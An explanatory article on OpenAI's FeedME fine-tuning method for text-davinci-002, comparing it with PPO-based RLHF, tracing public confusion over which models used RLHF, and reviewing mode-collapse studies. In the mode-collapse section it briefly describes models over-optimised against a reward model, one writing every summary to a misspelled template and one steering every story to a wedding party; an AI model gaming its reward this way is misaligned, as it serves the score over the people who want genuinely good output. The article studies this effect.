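# FeedME: the supervised fine-tuning behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002

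## How FeedME works and how it differs from PPO training

FeedME is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further so that it gives better answers. OpenAI used it to make text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which developers could use in 2022 through the company's paid programming interface (API). The model is trained on answers that people wrote and on answers from earlier models that human raters scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. This makes it more likely to produce similar answers. FeedME does not use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates new answers throughout training and a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores them, though many users thought text-davinci-002 was trained that way.

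OpenAI's public definition of the method was a single line in its "Model index for researchers", a web page it has since removed. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) repeats the line almost word for word, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models for Instruction Controllable Summarization* (Liu, Fabbri et al., 2023) reproduces it in an appendix. Most other details of the method have been reconstructed.

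What the name stands for is a little uncertain. Ye and colleagues expand it as "Feedback Made Easy", as does *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues. Both papers first appeared in March 2023, and both cite OpenAI documents for the method. *SuperHF* (2023), a Stanford-led paper from that October by Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, also uses the phrase. It credits the phrase to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, but that paper describes no model trained in this way. No known OpenAI document spells out the name, so the expansion rests on outside researchers, who may well have learned it from someone at the company.

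### The InstructGPT recipe

A pretrained model such as GPT-3 is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

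Ouyang and colleagues began with SFT and added two further steps. About 40 contractors, the labelers, supplied the human data.

In the first step, labelers wrote demonstrations, or example answers, for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers had also written most of the prompts (11,295 of 12,725), and API customers had submitted the rest. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its answers.

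The second step produced a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, and the reward model trained on the pairs. For a single prompt, the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used amounts to:

$$L_{RM} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\Big(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_l)\, -\, r_\theta(x,\,y_w)}\Big)$$

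Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the answer that the labeler preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* the other answer, *r<sub>θ</sub>* the reward model's score, and *K* the number of answers in the ranking. The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the team shifted the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

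Reinforcement learning came third. The team took the SFT model, gave it prompts from a set of about 31,000 that customers had submitted, let it generate answers, scored them with the reward model and updated the weights with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This step needed no new human labels. PPO maximized the following objective:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{RL}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

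The model in training is π<sup>RL</sup>, and π<sup>SFT</sup> is the SFT model it started from. The term with β penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model's probabilities. It is called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without a penalty of this kind, PPO tends to find answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. The last term, with weight γ, mixes in ordinary pretraining text to protect the model's performance on other tasks. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with this mixture unless otherwise specified.

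### The FeedME procedure

FeedME keeps the first of these steps and replaces the other two with a filter. Laid out in order, the procedure is:

1. Labelers write demonstrations for a set of prompts.
2. Existing models generate answers, or samples, to prompts.
3. Labelers rate the samples for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. OpenAI keeps the samples with a 7 and drops all the others.
5. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations and the surviving samples.

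OpenAI's one-line definition gives the training data and the rating threshold. The sequence of steps above is a natural inference from that definition, but OpenAI never published it, and may have combined the two kinds of example in stages.

Nor did OpenAI publish a loss function for FeedME. Supervised fine-tuning has a standard one, the negative log-likelihood of the target answers, and over the combined pool it reads:

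$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{demo}\,\cup\, D_{7/7}} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

*D<sub>demo</sub>* holds the demonstrations written by people, and *D<sub>7/7</sub>* holds the samples that labelers rated 7/7. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the training is again next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully selected body of text. In this form, the loss treats samples rated 7/7 the same as demonstrations.

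It therefore matters which models wrote the samples, because fine-tuning copies whatever habits the surviving answers share, including ones the labelers never noticed. Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, wrote in an online reply that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", and that probably few or none came from base models, which have had only pretraining. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained the models in the mix, which could have been SFT models, earlier FeedME models, PPO models or some of each. If they included PPO models, text-davinci-002 learned partly from answers by models trained with reinforcement learning, even though it was not trained that way itself.

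The source of the ratings also has to be inferred. Labelers on the InstructGPT project rated the "overall quality" of answers from 1 to 7, the same measure and scale that appear in the definition of FeedME. Ouyang and colleagues describe using these ratings to evaluate models and do not mention training on them. However, a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, says that the models on the API used "the same human feedback data" with a slightly different method. FeedME therefore probably drew on the InstructGPT ratings, at least for text-davinci-001, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

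### Differences from PPO training

The most visible difference between FeedME and PPO training is that FeedME has no reward model. Under PPO, a network trained on some tens of thousands of rankings can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person has read. A rating in FeedME covers only one answer. For this reason, Mukobi and colleagues consider the reward model a more efficient use of human judgment. However, a model trained with PPO can drift towards the reward model's errors, a problem FeedME avoids. FeedME is still exposed to the labelers' own errors, because a confident falsehood that they rate 7 goes into the training data.

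Even for the plain SFT models in the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI picked the final version by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. It may have done the same with FeedME. If so, a reward model affected which version was released, though not the training examples as OpenAI defined them.

Under PPO, the model also generates its own training data during the run. Each update changes its answers and the reward model scores the new ones, so a fault that appears halfway through can still receive a low score. FeedME's data set is complete before fine-tuning begins, and the model generates nothing during the run. Training therefore has no mechanism to catch a new fault if the model develops one, but the result is easier to trace to the data.

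FeedME also makes less use of bad answers. If labelers rank nine answers to a prompt, the reward model gets 36 pairs to learn from, and each pair carries information about what people dislike as well as what they like. FeedME trains only on the answers rated 7, perhaps one or two of the nine, and discards a 6 just as it discards a 1. Raising the probability of the remaining answers must lower the probability of others, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss does not direct that reduction at the worst answers.

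If none of a prompt's samples is rated 7, the prompt contributes only its demonstration, or nothing if no labeler wrote one. The sampled part of the pool will therefore lean towards prompts that the older models could already handle well, unless OpenAI corrected for this. PPO can still learn from a hard prompt whose answers all score poorly, because it can shift the model towards the answers that score less poorly than others.

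The labelers' task also differs. A labeler's overall strictness doesn't matter when they rank several answers against each other, but it matters a great deal with a cut-off at 7, because a generous labeler passes more answers into the training set than a strict one. Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when crowd workers judged summaries that models had written to specific requirements. Workers agreed little with one another when using an early interface with a rating scale, and the team moved to rankings. This is a reason for caution about FeedME's threshold, but it doesn't measure how reliable the threshold is, because the task was unusually demanding and the workers were not OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues report agreement of about 73% among OpenAI's labelers, but give no separate figure for how often two labelers would both award a 7.

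OpenAI did not mention a KL penalty for FeedME. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model stays near its starting point because the updates are small and training is stopped. The method still involves a KL divergence, because Mukobi and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing the divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to minimizing the divergence from the model's distribution to an ideal one defined by the rewards. The order matters when the model cannot match its target exactly. The first objective then heavily penalizes leaving out a kind of answer that the data contain, while the second heavily penalizes producing answers that are unlikely under the ideal distribution. When the model can match its target, the order stops mattering, and the two methods differ only in their targets.

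### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart the two targets can be. It assumes one prompt, no demonstrations, unlimited samples and a model that fits its target perfectly. The starting model gives three kinds of answer, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Labelers give a 7 to 10% of A answers, 40% of B answers and 50% of C answers.

For FeedME, we multiply each probability by the chance that a labeler gives the sample a 7. This gives 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, which add up to 0.27, so labelers give 27% of samples a 7. Dividing each product by 0.27 gives the proportions among those samples, and a model that imitated them perfectly would produce the same proportions.

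For PPO with a KL penalty, the ideal solution is the formula that Mukobi and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The starting model is π<sub>0</sub>, and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Let the rewards be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After FeedME | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
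| After PPO, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| After PPO, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

FeedME and PPO at β = 1 reduce the worst kind of answer by nearly the same amount, but they differ in how they affect B and C. After FeedME, B is the most common answer even though labelers like C best, because B was more common to begin with and passes the filter almost as often. The filter can improve C's odds against B only by the ratio of their pass rates, 0.5 to 0.4, which is a factor of 1.25. PPO improves the same odds by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. As developers lower β toward zero, C's probability approaches 1. FeedME has no setting that corresponds to β, so the ratings fix its target.

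Scheurer and colleagues similarly say that their own method of fine-tuning on selected answers aims for a varied distribution of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward.

However, the gap depends on the rewards. If the reward for each kind of answer were the logarithm of its chance of a 7, PPO at β = 1 would have exactly the same target as FeedME. The example shows that PPO can be adjusted to shift a model more or less strongly toward highly rated answers, while the pass rates limit the shift from a single round of filtering. It does not show that PPO always concentrates a model's answers more than FeedME does.

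If the model that FeedME produced supplies the samples for a second round, and labelers filter them at the same rates, the shares become roughly 0.05, 0.47 and 0.49, with C the largest. This kind of compounding could have occurred, since some of the models in Leike's "mix of previously trained models" may themselves have come out of FeedME. Demonstrations would also change the result. If they made up half of the original pool and were all of kind C, the target would be about 0.09, 0.22 and 0.69, which is closer to PPO's target than to the target from the filtered samples alone.

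Real training also departs from the ideal in a way the table doesn't show. A model that makes many passes over a limited set of answers can become more certain of them than the data warrant, and its outputs may then become less varied even though it isn't being trained to maximize a reward.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

The public record lacks most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the training:

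- how many demonstrations and how many top-rated samples the pool contained, and for how many prompts
- the proportion of demonstrations to samples, and whether OpenAI gave one sort more weight
- which models supplied the samples, how OpenAI had trained them, and with what settings they generated text
- the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the other hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before a run), as well as the rule for choosing the final version
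- whether a single labeler's 7 was enough for a sample to pass

The figures in the InstructGPT paper are poor substitutes for FeedME's own training figures. The 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and the 16 passes over the data describe SFT models trained without any filtered samples, and OpenAI called the models on its API "updated versions" of those in the paper. The paper's evaluations also didn't include a FeedME model. Labelers preferred the PPO models' answers to those of models trained on demonstrations alone, but the evaluations don't show how much of that advantage could have been gained by adding samples rated 7 out of 7 to the supervised training data.

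## Which OpenAI models used RLHF, and how the confusion arose

OpenAI offered three text-davinci models on its API and, by its own account, trained only text-davinci-003 with RLHF. It released that model on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced that RLHF was the core technique behind its InstructGPT models and that these models were now the API's default, so many users concluded that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had also been trained with RLHF.

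### The models and their training

In this table, a double dagger (‡) marks entries that depend on other people's copies of the removed model index, and a dagger (†) marks entries that rest on recollection or inference.

| Model | Base model | Release | Stated training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci (GPT-3)† | January 2021† | Supervised learning on demonstrations† |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci (GPT-3)‡ | January 2022† | FeedME‡ |
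| code-davinci-002 | None (itself a base model) | March 15, 2022 | Pretraining on text and code‡ |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002‡ | March 15, 2022 | FeedME‡ |
| text-davinci-003 | Not stated; "an improvement" on text-davinci-002‡ | November 28, 2022 | PPO against a reward model‡ |
| ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI did not name | November 30, 2022 | SFT, then RLHF |

The row for davinci-instruct-beta is the least certain. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had deployed an earlier version of the InstructGPT models in January 2021, but did not name it. The name comes from a forum commenter's recollection of the first GPT-3 model for following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that the earlier version was trained by supervised learning on part of the demonstration data. There may have been more than one such model, since *Do Prompt-Based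 Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports that OpenAI released at least two "Instruct Series" models, one after the other, during that research.

OpenAI didn't name text-davinci-001 in the announcement either. Users were comparing it with text-davinci-002 when the newer model came out in mid-March, so it was available by then. It was most likely released in January, when the default model changed. The March date comes from a forum thread, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*.

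The starting point of text-davinci-003 matters more because it determines whether that model also went through FeedME. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) describes it as text-davinci-002 with further training by PPO. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) describes it as built "on top of" text-davinci-002. The surviving copies of the index don't show whether this is right. The version that Ye and colleagues give describes text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which could equally mean a better product or a continued training run. OpenAI could have started again from code-davinci-002 with new demonstrations.

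The record has a similar gap for ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) reported that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, but OpenAI said only that it had started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI did say that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected the data differently. For the supervised stage, for instance, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

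OpenAI also listed FeedME for two models smaller than davinci, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, according to a forum user's transcription of the index.

OpenAI shut down all three text-davinci models on January 4, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its record of retired models. The record gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002: March 23, 2023 in a list of Codex models (OpenAI's models for writing code), and January 4, 2024 in a list of base models. Researchers can no longer run new tests on the FeedME models through the API and have to work from saved outputs.

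### What OpenAI published, and when

OpenAI's announcement of January 27, 2022 presented the research and the product together. OpenAI wrote that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful, and described the InstructGPT paper's three training steps. It stated twice that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the API, without qualification in the opening paragraph but with a footnote the second time. In that footnote, labelled B, OpenAI said it had trained the deployed models with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

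No such publication is known. The closest is the one-line definition of FeedME in the model index, which came out about ten months later.

OpenAI's launch post for text-davinci-002, in March, was about new functions for editing text and inserting passages into it. OpenAI called text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 the latest versions of GPT-3 and Codex, but did not mention how it had trained them. In the forum thread for the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a user asked whether a paper or blog post explained how it was done. Another asked about the model's size and its newer training data. A reply confirmed that the data ran to June 2021, but did not discuss fine-tuning.

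OpenAI finally named the methods in its model index. Liu and colleagues reproduce the entries for text-davinci-002, which has the FeedME definition, and text-davinci-003, which has "Reinforcement learning (PPO) with reward models trained from comparisons by humans." Ye and colleagues' copy also lists FeedME for text-davinci-001.

A forum comment from 2025 dates the index to October 2022, but evidence from 2022 points to late November. A forum post that November, which corrected the belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, treated footnote B as everything OpenAI had published on the difference. Someone then replied that OpenAI had just released a description of its models. Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, referred readers to the index in its post about text-davinci-003, *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* VentureBeat quoted that post on November 30,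 the day ChatGPT launched, so the index was public by then. An earlier version may have gone unnoticed in October, but the 2025 comment is the only evidence for it.

The index also appears to have introduced the name GPT-3.5 to the public. The commenter who recalled davinci-instruct-beta remembers it this way, and this fits the March launch post, in which OpenAI still called text-davinci-002 a version of GPT-3. Until the index came out, users didn't know the model's fine-tuning method or that its base was a newer model trained on both text and code. Anyone who attributed text-davinci-002's improvement over text-davinci-001 to RLHF was wrong about the fine-tuning method, which was FeedME for both models, and missed the change of base model.

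In its post, Scale AI called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002. By mid-2023, OpenAI's general list of models also described text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that the index itself was no longer accessible as of April 1, 2024, and cite an archived snapshot instead.

Clearer documentation didn't end the confusion. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* correctly describes text-davinci-002 as a supervised model, but mentions only the demonstrations, not the samples rated 7/7. Mukobi and colleagues trained their own "FeedME" model on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs. Their filter was looser than OpenAI's, because the better of two poor answers would pass it.

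### Two meanings of "InstructGPT"

Much of the confusion comes from the name "InstructGPT", which Ouyang and colleagues used for the models they had trained with PPO. OpenAI also used it for a line of products, and switched between the two meanings in the announcement without noting the change.

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that "these InstructGPT models" had been in beta on the API for more than a year. That can only describe the product line, because OpenAI trained the PPO models in the paper on prompts that customers had submitted to the beta version. A reader could have inferred this from the sentence and the footnote about January 2021, but few people read product announcements that closely.

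OpenAI kept using "InstructGPT" in the wider sense in later documents. *Deprecations* lists text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, along with three smaller models, under the heading "InstructGPT models". OpenAI announced their retirement in a 2023 post, *GPT-4 API general availability*, which described the replacement as an "InstructGPT-style model" trained similarly to text-davinci-003. If davinci-instruct-beta was the model from January 2021, the product name covered three training methods over its lifetime: supervised learning on demonstrations, FeedME and PPO.

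text-davinci-002 belongs to the InstructGPT product line but is not one of the models in the InstructGPT paper. Inferring from the InstructGPT label that it was trained with RLHF confuses the two.

### Whether FeedME counts as RLHF

The term "RLHF" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means reinforcement learning against a reward model, which excludes FeedME.

In the broadest sense, RLHF is any training that uses human feedback. FeedME clearly fits this definition, because labelers' ratings determine which samples the model learns from. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations might also fit, if an example written by a labeler counts as feedback. The term would then cover nearly all instruction-following models of the period, whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning.

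Some people use an intermediate sense: any reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human raters. Whether FeedME qualifies is a harder question, and there is a mathematical argument that it comes close. Suppose the reward *R(y)* is 1 if a labeler gives answer *y* a 7, and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the model's expected reward, which is the direction in which a simple reinforcement learning algorithm moves the weights, is

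$$\nabla_\theta\, E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] = E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

On the right-hand side, every answer with a reward of 0 drops out, leaving an average of the gradients that raise the log-probability of the answers rated 7. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers moves the weights in the same direction, so for a single prompt, one small step of fine-tuning on filtered samples is also a step of reinforcement learning.

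The equation holds only if the samples come from the current version of the model being trained. Each update changes the model, so a simple reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind would need new samples each time, but FeedME keeps using the old ones. According to Jan Leike, those samples came from a mix of earlier models, so the equation probably didn't hold even at the first step. The equation also doesn't cover the demonstrations.

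In a forum discussion, one participant would call the method reinforcement learning if developers repeat the cycle of sampling, rating and imitation. Another objected that reinforcement learning should push a model towards the best available behaviour, whereas imitating a pool of good answers teaches it to produce typical ones. This objection is strongest if every answer above some standard gets a 7, because repeated rounds then don't favour the best answers, whereas they would if better answers were more likely to get a 7. The case for calling FeedME reinforcement learning depends on whether OpenAI ran it in rounds, which OpenAI hasn't said.

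The narrow sense is more useful for describing OpenAI's models. OpenAI separated FeedME from PPO in the index, and anyone explaining a model's behaviour needs to know whether it was optimized against a reward model.

### The charge that OpenAI lied

In 2025 a forum user accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The user had previously thought the company deceitful in other matters but honest about its science, and saw this case as clear proof that it was deceitful there too. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model from the paper. This user said that the documentation was easy to misread and that the company did little to correct the mistake, though individual researchers did correct it. The first user challenged the second to name anyone who had read the documents correctly between the January announcement and the publication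 of the index, and repeated that OpenAI had been lying, or at the very least extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022.

The reply is right about text-davinci-002 in particular. OpenAI published the announcement almost seven weeks before it released that model, and said nothing about training at the release. The announcement therefore contains no false statement about text-davinci-002. The timing also means that footnote B, which people later cited as a disclosure about that model, could only have described its predecessors.

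The charge is stronger for the models that were on the API in January. OpenAI wrote that RLHF was its core technique for training InstructGPT models, and that InstructGPT models were the new default. Together these statements imply that customers were getting RLHF models. The term can't be read broadly here, because OpenAI described RLHF in the same announcement as training a reward model and then maximizing its score with PPO. OpenAI also reported that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. That result was for the models in the paper, but customers would naturally have applied it to the default models.

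Footnote B is the main evidence against a deliberate lie. In this footnote to a sentence about the default models, OpenAI disclosed that their training differed. A company determined to hide the difference could have left it out. But "slightly different" is a poor description of a method without the reward model or the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had presented as central in the announcement. A reader who found the footnote would have expected a variant of RLHF.

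The accuser's challenge also has some merit. The writer of the November 2022 correction had spent months attributing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF in conversations with dozens of people, and none of them had objected. This is good evidence that the documents misled attentive readers, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead them. It is fair to call the January announcement misleading, along with the company's silence until the index appeared, but an accusation of lying would require some sign that OpenAI meant readers to draw the wrong conclusion, and the footnote is weak evidence that it didn't.

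## What the behaviour of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shows

The best-known evidence about FeedME's effects comes from a study that attributed them to RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, showed that text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Janus called this marked loss of variety in a model's outputs "mode collapse".

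### The favourite number

In the central test, Janus asked the model for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began its answer with "Ok, the integer is". OpenAI's API reported the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so Janus could read them directly instead of counting answers. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. When Janus reworded the request, the most likely number often changed, usually to 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%, compared with about 1% for each number in an even spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an earlier version of the test, in which an InstructGPT model gave 63 a probability of 36%, and also attributes the result to training with human feedback.

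People are poor at choosing random numbers, so a model that predicts what a person would answer should also favour some numbers over others. To rule out this explanation for text-davinci-002's uneven answers, Janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The model still favoured the highest number, and a reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that it gave a 6 a probability above 73%. But when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did, so fine-tuning had not removed its ability to produce an even spread.

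The model also repeated itself in longer answers. Asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the words probabilities above 99%. This reply was less common than the post made it seem. A reader who measured the first words found that 36% of answers began with "There", the usual start of the evasive reply, while about half simply confirmed that bugs are real. Another reader had guessed from the post that about 90% of answers were evasive.

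Janus then raised the temperature, which evens out a model's probabilities when it generates text. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the answers turned into nonsense before they became more varied. Janus also rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue. The model often returned to the same conclusion, once word for word.

RLHF seemed a natural cause. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the uncertainty of the text it predicts, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the outputs that score best. Janus also had two examples of OpenAI models over-optimised against a reward model. One wrote nearly every summary to the same misspelled template. The other, rewarded for positive sentiment, steered every story towards a wedding party.

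Janus later learned of the mistake from several sources, removed "due to RLHF" from the title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" in the text. The measurements are still valid because they didn't depend on the cause. The two over-optimized models still show that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of sameness, but text-davinci-002 shows that some other method can too. Davinci was also a doubtful comparison, because text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002. Janus suspected this in a footnote and reported that code-davinci-002's random-number predictions were usually very similar to davinci's, so the contrast with text-davinci-002 probably holds.

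### The same prompts on text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 let researchers compare FeedME with PPO. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, made this comparison using some of Janus's prompts. The first version mistakenly used davinci as the base model, and the team added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out the error. On the prompt asking for a random number, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97 as text-davinci-002 had.

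The team compared the models by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For 101 equally likely integers, the entropy is 6.7 bits. It falls to 2.9 bits if one integer has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, and to zero if one integer is certain. Across four prompts, the team found no consistent ordering of the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

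However, the choice of prompts partly explains this result. Two came from Janus's post, and the team agreed that text-davinci-002 had collapsed on those. The other two imitated a Python session and a command line, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave varied numbers in a Python session. The mixed results show that the collapse depends heavily on the prompt, but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning had no general effect on question-and-answer prompts.

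The follow-up also weakened one of Janus's other examples. text-davinci-002 had kept ending a story about a lawyer for a Google chatbot by having the narrator leave. When the team gave davinci most of the same story, the narrator left in six of ten continuations, so the ending wasn't unique to the fine-tuned model. This doesn't show that davinci was equally narrow, because the team used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

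### Explanations for the collapse

The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, protected text-davinci-003. Such a penalty would be large if a model that initially gave a hundred numbers equal probability came to put 70% on one of them.

But the penalty only discourages large changes, and how strongly it does so depends on its weight, β. In PPO's ideal solution, a reward advantage of *r* multiplies an answer's odds by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>. Raising one number's probability from 1 in 101 to 70% multiplies its odds by about 233, which takes a reward advantage of about 5.5β. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.55 would be enough. OpenAI has not published the value of β for text-davinci-003. In the InstructGPT recipe, the penalty also keeps the model close to the SFT model, so if supervised training had already narrowed the answers, the penalty would help keep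 them narrow.

Later research also gives reason to doubt that the KL penalty is enough to preserve variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites many studies in which RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs despite the penalty. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that preference training with such a penalty can amplify the most common preferences.

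Another explanation is that text-davinci-002 copied its habits from models trained with RLHF. Jan Leike's remark that the samples came from previously trained models doesn't rule this out. A forum comment from the period quotes a further sentence from OpenAI's documentation, which says OpenAI trained FeedME models by "distilling the best completions from all of our models". Taken literally, that includes PPO models. (The quoted sentence also expands FeedME as "feedback made easy", so outside researchers probably got that expansion from OpenAI.) *Generative AI mode collapse* describes later models that similarly picked up ChatGPT's sameness from its outputs, without any RLHF of their own.

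The Conjecture team objected that samples from RLHF models probably did not cause the collapse, since text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model and did not collapse on the prompt. But text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so it can't have supplied the samples used to train text-davinci-002. The models that did supply them may have behaved differently, and nobody outside OpenAI has tested them on these prompts.

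A forum commenter proposed the simpler explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to give its single most likely answer wherever it can. This is usually what users want. If a model is 80% sure that a claim is true, it should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times out of five. Labelers also rate one answer at a time, so someone who reads "97" can't tell whether the model always gives that number or gives it once in a hundred tries. But this process should have made the base model's top answer, 42, even more likely. Janus instead found that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, so fine-tuning must also have changed which answers were most likely.

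### Sameness across whole texts

The random-number test measures only a single token. A commenter on the follow-up argued that this misses the sameness that matters most to users, because a model can have many possible next words at every step and still produce the same kind of text. The stories that always ended in a wedding party, for example, could have varied a great deal before the ending. The commenter had spent an evening generating Japanese-style verse with both models, and said that text-davinci-002 changed topics and even forms easily, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. The commenter's impression was that davinci was the most varied model and text-davinci-003 the least. The "97" prompt suggests the opposite order for the two fine-tuned models.

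This is one person's experience, but a later study measured a similar pattern. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by a base model and by Think, a fine-tuned version of it. Think's stories varied more in wording (0.80, up from 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20, down from 0.54). A researcher on the Conjecture follow-up had tried to measure differences in meaning between the OpenAI models' answers, but gave up because the tool rated similar answers as far apart.

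### Accuracy, length and human ratings

Scale AI tested the two models on more practical tasks. It had an interest in the result, because it supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the comparison on a product it was selling. In one test, the models saw four examples and then labelled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Accuracy was 91.6% for text-davinci-002 and 87.2% for text-davinci-003, a difference of 11 reviews, which may be due to chance.

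Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about the same as text-davinci-002's with four examples. So text-davinci-002 could do the task, but only when the prompt showed the format. This suggests that text-davinci-003 was better at interpreting the request, not at judging reviews.

In Scale AI's comparison on 60 introductions to Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's. When asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words and text-davinci-002 averaged 23. Scale AI found the extra text wordy but usually useful. It considered rhyme the most notable improvement, because text-davinci-003 wrote rhyming poems on request and text-davinci-002 mostly failed to. A stronger tendency to write conventional verse could explain both this success and the commenter's complaint.

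Scheurer and colleagues provide human ratings for an earlier FeedME model, text-davinci-001. Evaluators ranked summaries of 698 Reddit posts, and the share of each method's summaries that beat a human-written one was as follows:

| Method | Beat the human summary |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 (FeedME) | 22.5% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on text-davinci-001's summaries | 27.3% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 |
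| GPT-3 fine-tuned on summaries revised after written feedback | 31.3% ± 1.7 |

The last three had 5,000 training examples of this task, while text-davinci-001 was a general model, so its low ranking isn't surprising. The human summaries were also a demanding standard, since evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time.

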